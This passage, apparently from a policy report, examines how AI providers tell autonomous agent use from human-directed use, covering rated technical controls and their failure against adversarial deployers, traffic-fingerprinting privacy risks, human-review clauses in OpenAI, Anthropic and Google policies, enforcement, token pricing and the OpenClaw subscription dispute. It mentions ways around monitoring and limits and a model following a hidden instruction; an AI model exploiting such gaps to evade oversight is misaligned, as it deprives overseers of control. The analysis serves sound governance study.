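| 2. Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
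| 3. Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| 4. Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | 1 |

A second person independently rated seven of the controls, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one point more cautious on the other two. A rating of 1 means the technology exists, not that it works well as a control.

None of the six monitoring mechanisms records whether a person is directing the model. They cover token use, types of workload, cached and reasoning tokens, energy use, the region that served the request, and the customer's identity. Ansari also lists cryptographic signatures on tool calls, which can show that nobody altered a call after the model made it, but not that anyone approved it.

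Tool permissions and sandboxing both receive a rating of 1, but providers leave much of the work to the application. A provider can check that a "delete file" call has the right format, but the customer's harness usually decides whether to delete the file. Ansari says that only OpenAI has its own ready-made sandbox and that the other companies mostly give customers guidance. That seems to overlook Anthropic's Managed Agents, which had offered a hosted sandbox since April 2026, a month before the documentation Ansari used.

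The main weakness is that the ratings assume the deployer reports honestly and applies the controls it claims to have. Ansari tests this assumption by rating each control against adversaries with three levels of capability in four roles: the model's developer, its deployer, an end user and someone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the twenty controls are adequate against an end user with little capability, three against an end user with a state's resources, and none against a state that deploys the model itself.

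Ansari also counts integrators, who build a model into other systems, as deployers. This matters for telling autonomous use from human-directed use because an application maker often writes the harness, labels the requests and decides whether to ask for approval. A provider can enforce a rate limit without trusting the application maker's harness, labels or approval decisions, and Ansari finds that rate limits remain somewhat useful even against a state-level deployer.

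### The cost to privacy

Better detection generally lets providers or outsiders learn more about what people do. Even encrypted traffic reveals a good deal. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers how companies can find unauthorised agents on their computers, describes a system that identifies which agent produced a stream of encrypted traffic. The system achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed detections or false alarms. Another method inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's responses from the lengths of their tokens.

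*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) warns that an eavesdropper could use patterns in the timing and size of traffic to identify which agents someone uses, and then infer sensitive facts about that person. A provider doesn't need these methods for its own API because it can read the requests, but they show that collecting only timing and size can still put users' privacy at risk.

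Reading requests is even more intrusive. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. A provider that kept only hashes, as in the Bailian data, could still join many requests into sessions, but it would have no text to search for signs that a person was involved.

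## Usage rules on automated action, from case-by-case approval to published policies

A provider can ask customers before a product launches whether a person will supervise the model, rather than trying to work this out from traffic. Or it can publish rules requiring supervision and penalise customers who break them. OpenAI started by asking in 2020 and had stopped by the end of 2022. It now relies on published rules, as do Anthropic and Google.

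### OpenAI's review of each application

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, every application had to pass a "production review" before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the users would be.

Open-endedness was a key factor in OpenAI's reviews. The company was wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of customised text from any prompt with little effort. It listed constraints that could make them safer, including a human in the loop, limits on input and output length, and a restricted range of topics. The main worry was mass-produced text such as spam, since the GPT-3 models of the time did little besides continue a prompt, but the same questions would also have been very useful for reviewing an agent.

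On its review form, OpenAI asked developers for the maximum input and output lengths and for safeguards such as rate limits or human reviewers. Developers also had to submit a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), and OpenAI was still reviewing all of them.

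Developers could use OpenAI's use-case guidelines to judge whether an application was likely to be approved. The sample application in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a programming book, could answer questions only from a file of answers the developer supplied, so it seemed to fall into the "almost always approvable" category. Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or value to the user. OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers, but only if they accepted no more than 150 tokens of input, or about 110 words, and used its content filter.

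The rules for social media were stricter. On 26 February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reasoned that a tool for improving the user's own draft would still be acceptable, because a person had to supply the raw material. In its guidelines, OpenAI also disapproved of applications that wrote much of a video's script, but encouraged article writing. When a developer pointed this out in *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff confirmed that script writing was acceptable with a human in the loop.

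AI21, another company that sold access to language models, applied the same idea with a numerical limit. Its *Usage Guidelines* barred applications from automatically posting generated text to any public site where more than 100 people might see it, though a person could post the same text to any number of readers.

The limits in OpenAI's guidelines were sometimes easy to get around. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked about the 150-token cap and came away thinking that OpenAI might approve an application that split a 600-token text into four requests. An agent's harness does something similar when it divides a long job into short steps.

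Case-by-case rules were also hard to plan around. One developer complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that OpenAI had changed the rules halfway through a project and no longer allowed the application. Another, in *Query regarding a product*, had heard that OpenAI was shutting down Twitter bots but could see one still running. These are individual complaints, so they don't establish how often this happened.

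### Why OpenAI stopped asking for approval

OpenAI dismantled the process in stages. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the API's waiting list, as OpenAI (2021) announced, but continued to review applications before launch.
- On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application. It called this part of an "outcomes-based approach".
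- On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register applications at all, and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.
- On 15 February 2023 it merged its rules on use cases and content into a single policy.

OpenAI said it ended registration because it believed monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and because it wanted to reduce friction for developers before launch. Its notice is quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

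An OpenAI spokesperson said in March 2023 that the company had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year, according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, published at the same time, lists the end of the review among changes made over the previous six months, which fits the November date in the changelog, although TechCrunch presented it as a new decision.

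OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Its president, Greg Brockman, told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". TechCrunch pointed out that automation would reduce reviewers' workload and let OpenAI admit more applications, at a time when it was under pressure to make a profit.

A high approval rate can support arguments for or against case-by-case review. If nearly every application was harmless, review mostly delayed legitimate work. But developers could read the guidelines before applying, so many may have added safeguards or dropped an idea without being refused. OpenAI didn't say how many applications changed because of the review.

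There is better evidence against one of the original constraints, the caps on output length. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company imposed them because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it might be the greater risk.

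The pilot tested only length, so it doesn't show that human review was equally useless. OpenAI dropped both requirements as general conditions of launch but later required human review again for certain kinds of work.

AutoGPT, an early agent program, appeared less than five months after registration ended. Under the 2020 criteria, OpenAI would have had trouble approving a product that accepted any goal and could run commands without asking. But OpenAI might never have reviewed AutoGPT, because people ran it on their own computers with their own API keys. As soon as registration ended, developers asked whether applications could now have users bring their own keys. One suggested that OpenAI could detect such a service by looking for many keys used from one internet address, but that wouldn't work for a program running on thousands of separate laptops.

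### Human review in the current policies

OpenAI had already brought back a form of human review by February 2023. Its *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. Customers now had to arrange that review themselves, and OpenAI no longer checked before launch that they had.

The rule later expanded from advice to decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". It listed 13 areas, including housing, employment, credit, medicine and law enforcement.

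Since 20 November 2026 the rule has covered high-stakes "actions", which OpenAI defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording fits agents much better. Suppose a landlord decides to evict a tenant and an agent then fills in and files the court papers. Under the 2025 text, the landlord could argue that a person had made the only decision. The 2026 text lists submissions separately, so the landlord may also have to review the filing.

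The list of areas is now also open-ended, because OpenAI introduces it with "such as". The named areas are the same, although OpenAI has combined national security, intelligence and law enforcement into one entry. The policy doesn't define human review, so a customer could read the term as a specialist checking each case or as a clerk approving a batch.

Anthropic is more specific. It published its current rules on 8 October 2026, and the page for Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives an effective date of 12 November 2026. The policy identifies 11 areas in which a recommendation is high-risk, from legal advice and medical diagnosis to hiring and immigration status. In those areas Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets these conditions:

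- A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision.
- That person needs the training or experience to judge it, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change it.
- The person affected must be told clearly that AI produced the recommendation.

Anthropic exempts work that supports a recommendation but isn't itself one, such as internal research, drafting and summaries. A lawyer can therefore have Claude summarise a thousand documents overnight, but has to review the advice before it reaches the client. Anthropic also exempts cases where the model carries out a decision a person has already made. This seems to cover the landlord's agent, unless the agent prepares legal documents for someone to sign or file, which Anthropic lists as a high-risk legal use. The two companies' rules can differ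 on the same task even when both ask for human review.

Where the law allows, a system can pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit without a reviewer, as long as the result is wholly in the person's favour. A reduced payment doesn't qualify. This leaves reviewers more time for cases in which a mistake would hurt someone, though the insurer or government would still bear the cost of a wrong approval.

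The rules also apply to more customers than before. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the company's high-risk requirements to outputs that reached consumers, leaving out dealings between businesses. The 2026 text applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and exempts business operations only if they don't advise or decide about a specific individual. However, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

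Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy has a similar rule. The December 2024 version prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk areas such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing, unless a person supervises them. "Supervision" is looser than Anthropic's requirement of review by a qualified person, because someone could supervise a system without reading each decision.

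### Rules written for agents and machines

OpenAI also publishes rules for ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator. These rules date from July 2025 and also applied to people still using Operator. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI tells users not to make automated decisions in sensitive areas without human involvement, and separately tells them not to automate "actions like stock trading or other investment transactions". OpenAI had restricted some automated actions in its own product 16 months before it added the word to its general policy.

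*OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes an older policy, from January 2024, that prohibited developers from taking unauthorised actions on behalf of end users. An agent could still act alone if the user had authorised it.

Anthropic added guidance on agents in August 2025, citing the risk of large-scale abuse, malware and cyberattacks. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples such as flooding a crisis helpline with messages, manipulating online polls, clicking on adverts or posts to fake engagement, and using someone's stored password without permission. Nearly all of these would be wrong if a person did them by hand, but an agent makes them easier to do thousands of times. Under the current policy, customers are also responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

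The most detailed new rules cover machines. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company added them for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without a person's approval and could, for example, drive through a space with people in it, crush someone, release a hazardous chemical or give a patient a drug. The customer must then provide three safeguards:

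1. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
2. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.
3. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce safe limits on things such as speed, force, temperature and dose.

Anthropic assumes that the model may make a mistake or follow a hidden instruction, so it requires a separate safeguard to limit the damage. It does not require anyone to approve individual movements.

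### What each kind of rule restricts

Some of these clauses restrict autonomy directly by permitting an action only if a person reviews it. Others allow autonomous use but limit what can go wrong. A third group bans harmful results, however someone produces them.

| What the rule limits | Examples | Effect of having a person approve each action |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions; Anthropic's review of recommendations; AI21's rule on public posts | Makes the use acceptable |
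| Consequences | Anthropic's limits on the speed and force of equipment | Removes the need for the special safeguards |
| Harm by any means | Bans on malware, fraud and networks of fake accounts | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict automated political messaging differently. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* states that a campaign's workflow breaks the rules if it creates messages at scale or automates their distribution. A campaign that sends each email by hand still breaks the rules if the model wrote the emails in bulk. Anthropic prohibits automated messages to voters at scale when they conceal that a machine produced them. A campaign that sends a million AI-written emails and discloses that AI wrote them would break OpenAI's rule but not necessarily Anthropic's.

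Most clauses in both policies ban harm however it is caused, so they affect autonomous use only to the extent that harmful projects are more likely to be automated. The clauses on autonomy apply only to certain areas where an action could seriously affect a particular person. Neither company sets a general limit on the number of steps or the length of a run.

### Code repair, loan refusals and a robot arm

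Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix failing tests and goes to bed. The agent spends six hours reading files, changing code and running the tests. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions normally doesn't apply, since a failing test in a photo-sharing app, for example, doesn't affect anyone's rights or safety. Code repair isn't one of Anthropic's high-risk areas either. The programmer remains responsible if the agent breaks into another system, but doesn't have to approve any of its steps.

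Rules about human review could apply to a coding agent if the code controls a car's brakes and the agent also releases the update. OpenAI lists product safety components among the areas that require human review, so a person would have to review the release. Anthropic's rules on equipment would probably apply if the code ran on the machine without a qualified person checking it first. Few coding tasks are like this. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API study, so the largest known category of agent work is mostly free of rules about human review.

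A bank that uses a model to refuse loans automatically would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. OpenAI lists credit among the areas its rule covers, and a refusal materially affects the applicant. Anthropic requires the bank to have a qualified person review each refusal, with the power to reverse it, and to tell the applicant that it used AI. Anthropic would also require review of automatic approvals, because its exception for favourable results covers insurance, healthcare and public benefits but not loans. Google's 2024 rule focuses on harmful decisions, so it clearly covers refusals but may not cover approvals.

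The bank could still automate much of the process under Anthropic's rules. Claude could copy an applicant's income from a payslip into a form, and a fixed formula chosen by people at the bank could then refuse everyone below a certain figure. Anthropic exempts fixed rules when the model makes no judgement about the individual. If Claude instead scored how creditworthy the applicant seemed, the requirement would apply, even though the applicant might see no difference between the two systems.

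Human review can also become a formality. A loan officer who had to check 960 refusals in an eight-hour day would have 30 seconds for each. Anthropic's requirement for meaningful review seems to rule this out, although it doesn't set a minimum time. OpenAI's text requires review but doesn't say it must be meaningful.

The third case is a workshop where Claude directs a robot arm that moves metal parts between machines. The arm could crush someone's hand, and nobody approves its movements. Anthropic's policy lets the arm run like this all day if a qualified person can watch and stop it, its own controller caps its speed and force, and it stops safely when the internet connection fails. The policy doesn't require one supervisor per arm, so one person could perhaps oversee several if they could observe and stop each one.

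A household robot may not need these safeguards if it stays within the manufacturer's limits and could cause only discomfort or inconvenience. The workshop could also avoid them by having a qualified person check the arm's planned path before it moves. OpenAI has no equivalent section on machines. Its rule could cover the arm, because it mentions a person's safety and the listed areas are only examples, but a workshop owner would have to guess whether it does.

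The physical safeguards have an advantage over review because a speed limit built into the controller works even when the supervisor is not watching. Loan refusals have no obvious equivalent. A bank could cap the number of refusals per day, but that would not help an applicant it had wrongly refused.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

OpenAI's 2020 review could stop an application before it had any users. Enforcement now mostly begins after a customer has started using the model. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations and may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a warning first, and it also applies to people who use Claude through cloud companies or other firms' products.

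Anthropic can also block an output in real time, but a block doesn't necessarily mean the customer broke the rules. Legitimate security research, for example, can look much like an attack, and researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. A customer who loses access may not return through a new account or someone else's.

Under OpenAI's gentler 2023 policy, the company might first ask a customer to change the product, and might suspend or close the account after repeated or serious violations. In 2024 the penalties for custom versions of ChatGPT included warnings, limits on sharing and exclusion from OpenAI's GPT Store. Under the current policy, customers can lose access or face other, unspecified penalties, and they can appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else.

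For an honest developer, the timing of enforcement can matter as much as the penalty. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one forum user worried about spending months on an application only to learn after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Another replied that the old process had long delays. Under that process, though, a refusal would at least have come before customers relied on the product.

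There is little published data on how well these rules work. In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, including for spam promoting dubious medical products and for racist role-play. It didn't report how many it had missed. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement says it found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, but gives no total. Neither company's current policy includes figures on enforcement.

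These examples also come from bans on harmful activity. They don't show whether either company has ever caught a customer skipping a required human review. A skipped review would be much harder to detect, because the decisions might look normal in API traffic and the review would take place inside the customer's company.

### Outcomes and detection

OpenAI's failed length limits are one of the better arguments for rules based on outcomes. Output length was easy to measure, but limiting it did little to prevent misuse. The number of steps an agent takes could be a similarly poor guide to risk, since autonomy and risk often diverged in Anthropic's API study. A general rule against long unattended runs would stop the programmer's overnight repairs but wouldn't prevent a fraudster from committing serious fraud in one short run.

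Outcome-based rules also remain useful as products change. OpenAI's ban on fraud applies to chatbots, agents and whatever products replace them. Such rules let developers try an unusual idea without first persuading a reviewer that it fits an approved category.

Such rules are hard to enforce because they depend on someone noticing the outcome. A provider may see an agent write a phishing email but not see whether anyone lost money. It may learn about the loss weeks later, when closing the account doesn't help the victim. OpenAI made better monitoring a condition of ending its review, and the argument for ending it depends on how well that monitoring works.

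Rules that require human review depend less on detection when customers are willing to comply. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 lenders want to refuse loans automatically. Because of the policy, 70 add a reviewer, and the provider catches 3 of the other 30. The rule has stopped 73 unattended systems, 70 of them without enforcement. High compliance is plausible because banks have lawyers, answer to regulators and want to protect their reputations. If 100 criminal groups ignored a ban on phishing, the provider would stop 10 of them at the same 10% detection rate.

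Such a rule also barely affects human-directed use, since a lender whose staff already review every refusal only has to make sure that the reviewers are qualified and that applicants know about the AI. This makes it one of the more precise ways to reduce autonomous use within the listed areas. A lender could avoid the rule by moving to an open-weight model, but switching between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would help much less because all three have some version of it.

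In 2020, OpenAI partly addressed the problem of detecting missing human reviewers by having developers describe any humans in the loop on a form and provide a video of the application. A developer could have lied or removed the reviewer after approval, but OpenAI would have had a specific claim to check later. Its current policies require human review in more areas, but OpenAI doesn't routinely ask customers to show how they do it. A provider could request that evidence only from customers in areas such as credit and medicine and let others launch without waiting for approval, though it would still have to find lenders that misdescribed their business.

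## Prices, rate limits and subscription terms

A provider can charge for an agent's work, or cap it, without finding out whether anyone reviews that work. Its servers already count every token, and customers can't lower the count by misdescribing their business. But the provider can't tell from a token count whether anyone is supervising the agent. A price or cap can therefore affect unattended agents differently from people only if the two use tokens differently.

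### The input cost of a loop

An agent loop resends its history with every request. Suppose the first request contains *s* tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each step adds *k* tokens of model output and tool results. The second request then contains *s* + *k* tokens, the third *s* + 2*k*, and the *n*th *s* + (*n* − 1)*k*. Over the whole run, the input adds up to:

total input = *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

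The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the second grows roughly with its square. A value of 5,000 for *s* is realistic for computer use, since the tool definitions alone add about 4,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. With that value and *k* = 2,000, ten steps take 140,000 input tokens and a hundred take 10.4 million. Ten separate ten-step runs would take only 1.4 million, so the single long run costs about 7.4 times as much for the same number of steps.

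Caching lowers this cost considerably, because only 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens are new and the rest repeat text the provider has just processed. For most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated input, and it charges less for the newest ones. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists repeated input at a twentieth of the normal price for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from a tenth for GPT-6 Astra.

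| Price of repeated input | One 100-step run, in full-price tokens | Ten 10-step runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 10.4 million | 1.4 million | 7.4 |
| A tenth (GPT-6 Astra, older Claude models) | 1.22 million | 347,000 | 3.5 |
| A twentieth (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5) | 713,000 | 289,000 | 2.5 |
| A fortieth (Claude Fable 5.2) | 458,000 | 259,000 | 1.8 |

These figures omit the charges for output and for writing new text to the cache, which narrow the gap further. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to write text to a five-minute cache. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, the hundred-step run costs about $6.07 and the ten short runs cost about $4.53, so the long run costs about a third more.

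The $1.54 saving in tokens is tiny compared with the cost of the supervision needed to achieve it. A programmer paid $60 an hour who spends 30 seconds approving each of the hundred steps adds $50 of labour.

### How caching treats slow reviewers

The cache can make supervised work more expensive. By the fiftieth request in this example, the history is 103,000 tokens long. If the request arrives while the cache is still valid, its input costs about 4 cents on Fable 5.2. If a reviewer takes longer than the five minutes the cache lasts, the program has to write the whole history to the cache again, for $1.03. An unsupervised agent can also lose the cache while it waits for a slow test, but it doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. Developers can pay more for a cache that lasts an hour on Anthropic's service, or 12 hours on OpenAI's.

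Some models do carry a surcharge for long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the input price and one and a half times the output price for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. The example loop would reach that length at step 135. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens, but the company's larger current models cost the same per token up to a million.

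Developers can avoid most of this cost through compaction. If the harness replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after every ten steps, the hundred-step run takes about 1.6 million input tokens instead of 10.4 million, even with no cache discount. Compaction doesn't help someone who pays the surcharge for pasting a very long contract into a single question, because there is no history to summarize.

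### Discounts for work nobody is waiting for

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batches, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* gives a target of 24 hours for completing a batch. Batches work well for independent requests, such as classifying 100,000 customer complaints, but poorly for tool loops, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A hundred-step run would last more than three months if every step took the full 24 hours.

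OpenAI has also offered discounts that an agent loop can use more easily. Its Flex service charges half price for slower responses, but OpenAI's *Flex processing* warns that the service may refuse requests when computing capacity is short. OpenAI is phasing out Flex and won't add it to new models. For GPT-6.2 Astra and some other models, OpenAI now takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight.

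All of these discounts favour unattended work, so they encourage autonomous use. A person approving each step needs the next response within seconds and pays the full rate, or double that for Anthropic's fast mode. The discounts make commercial sense for providers because work that can wait fills servers that would otherwise sit idle.

### Rate limits by customer tier

Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives several purposes for its caps, including reducing misuse, managing capacity and sharing resources fairly among users. OpenAI also cites fairness and the load on its servers, since a surge of requests can slow the service for everyone. Anthropic moves customers up through its tiers automatically, according to their usage history and account standing:

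| Anthropic tier | Monthly spending cap | New input tokens per minute, Fable 5.2 | New input tokens per minute, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Build | $1,000 | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4 million | 10 million |

A new customer may begin below the Start tier, and large customers negotiate their own limits. OpenAI's standard limits rise more steeply. *OpenAI API rate limits*, a guide from the software vendor Respan, lists a limit on the flagship models of one million tokens per minute for a new organisation, and 40 million once it has bought $500 of credit.

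OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their rate limits considerably. *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025) records that OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute. Anthropic's highest standard tier then allowed 2 million input tokens per minute, and its Start tier now allows the same for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic doesn't count input read from the cache toward its rate limits, so they barely affect a single agent. If the example agent takes a step every ten seconds, it adds 12,000 new input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per minute. A Start customer could run about 33 such agents on Fable 5.2 before reaching the output limit of 100,000 tokens per minute. But at $6.07 a run, those agents would reach the $500 monthly spending cap in about 40 minutes, and the API would then reject their requests until the next month unless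 the customer obtained a higher limit.

These caps can stop a small customer from running a large fleet of agents, but they apply to the whole organisation, so a firm with several hundred employees could reach the same limits even if a person approved every step. Anthropic's recent "ramp limit" is a little more selective. It restricts how quickly a customer's usage can grow from one minute to the next, and the company advises customers to start scheduled jobs slowly. A fleet of agents that all start at midnight is more likely to hit this limit than staff arriving at work over an hour, but the fleet's developer can avoid it by staggering the start times.

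### OpenClaw and the flat monthly fee

API customers pay for each token, but Claude subscribers pay a fixed $20 to $200 a month for a usage allowance that resets. The allowance costs much less than the same usage through the API. In early 2026, many subscribers began using theirs to run a third-party agent.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It has a lasting memory, can use tools and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Users could log in with a Claude subscription and leave it running day and night.

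Anthropic first responded by changing a server setting, and OpenClaw, OpenCode and several other outside harnesses stopped working, according to 字母榜's Chinese-language article *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In mid-February Anthropic revised its terms to allow subscription logins only in Claude Code and on its chat site. The block can't have been complete, because Anthropic was still preparing to end subscribers' coverage for these tools in April.

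That coverage ended at noon Pacific time on 4 April. *Tell HN*, a Hacker News post by the user firloop, reproduces the email Anthropic sent to subscribers. Subscribers could still log in to OpenClaw with their Claude accounts, but would have to pay for "extra usage", which Anthropic meters separately. The company enforced the rule against OpenClaw first and planned to extend it to all outside harnesses. It offered refunds and a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Its help page, *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026), presented the credit as a celebration of its new usage bundles.

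On 13 May Anthropic announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for what it called programmatic usage, which would be charged at API prices. The credit would be worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. According to gihyo.jp (2026), it would cover the Agent SDK, the command `claude -p` (which carries out one instruction and exits), Claude Code's automated jobs on GitHub, and third-party apps built on the SDK. Interactive use of Claude Code would still count against the ordinary allowance.

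This came closer than the April rule to separating autonomous from human-directed use, but it still misclassified some use. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that running Claude Code inside the editor would draw on the new credit. A programmer who approved every change in Zed would therefore have drawn on the credit meant for agents, while someone who left a loop running in Anthropic's own terminal program could have stayed on the ordinary allowance.

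Anthropic abandoned the plan on the day it was due to start, two hours after announcing that it had taken effect, according to 字母榜. Its present terms, as set out in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* and its conditions for Claude Code, depend on how the software connects:

- Subscribers who sign in with their plan can use the Agent SDK and `claude -p` within their ordinary limits.
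- Outside developers may not offer a Claude login in their own products or send requests through subscribers' credentials. Anthropic tells them to use API keys.
- A company may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let each user sign in to it.
- Since 7 October, the more expensive plans have included API credits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* gives amounts of $100 and $200 a month for individuals, and excludes interactive Claude Code.

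As of July, the flat rate still did not cover harnesses with their own login. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces a warning shown in one such harness, the Pi Coding Agent, that Anthropic would bill its use per token. The October credit helps users of these harnesses somewhat, since anyone with an API key can spend it in any harness. On the example figures, $200 buys about 33 runs of 100 steps each with Fable 5.2.

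### Capacity, or favouring Claude Code

Anthropic cited capacity as the reason for the April change, telling subscribers that outside tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of these tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

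The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the number of OpenClaw instances at more than 135,000, though some may not have used Claude. It estimates that one instance running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access. That may be too high, since the article lists Claude Opus 4.6 at three times Anthropic's own price. Even at a tenth of the lower estimate, two days of API use would equal the price of a $200 subscription.

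Critics on Hacker News reasonably replied that subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits, which no outside tool could exceed. One user estimated that filling a five-hour window took about 10% of the weekly allowance, which would allow roughly 50 hours of heavy use a week, however the subscriber spends it. Another pointed out that Claude Code's own `/loop` command could use up a plan's allowance just as easily. The critics argued that Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone if capacity was the problem.

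A limit on each subscriber doesn't keep total usage constant, because most people never reach their limit. Suppose that 90 of 100 subscribers use 15% of their allowance and 10 use all of it, for an average of 23.5%. If OpenClaw leads 20 of the light users to use their full allowance, the average rises to 40.5%, and the company needs 72% more computing power although nobody has exceeded a limit. Lower limits for everyone would have prevented this, but they would also have restricted people who sometimes have a busy afternoon.

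The harness also affects how much each task costs to serve. If it keeps changing the beginning of its prompts, the provider can't reuse the cache and has to process the whole history again. After the announcement, Cherny contributed improvements to OpenClaw's caching, which fits the capacity explanation and makes it less likely that Anthropic simply wanted to destroy the product.

Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out the open-source original. He had announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, so the restrictions also affected a project with ties to a rival. The timing is weaker evidence of a competitive motive than it looks, because 字母榜 places the first server-side block before the mid-February change in terms. The choice of target is better evidence, because Anthropic kept its own looping and scheduling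 features on the flat rate but charged extra for outside harnesses, even when a person was approving each step.

Both explanations are probably right about different things. Capacity explains why Anthropic had to limit something that spring, but not why the limit depended on who had written the software. Anthropic could have used a hybrid rule, suggested by one Hacker News user, that counted heavy use more strongly the longer it continued around the clock, whatever the tool. That rule would have applied to Claude Code too, and would have affected unattended agents much more than people, who have to sleep.

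### OpenAI's choices and the limits of autumn 2026

OpenAI continued to support OpenClaw, an outside software product, after Anthropic cut it off, and in May OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Axios expected every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually. GitHub did so in June, when it began charging Copilot customers by usage.

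OpenAI limited volume instead. In September it brought back a five-hour limit for its Plus and Business Standard plans and made some models use up the allowance faster than others, according to *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a post on the critical blog The AI Downside. Such limits apply equally to OpenClaw and Codex. They also interrupt a programmer who is watching every step of a long session, whereas an unattended agent can wait for the next window.

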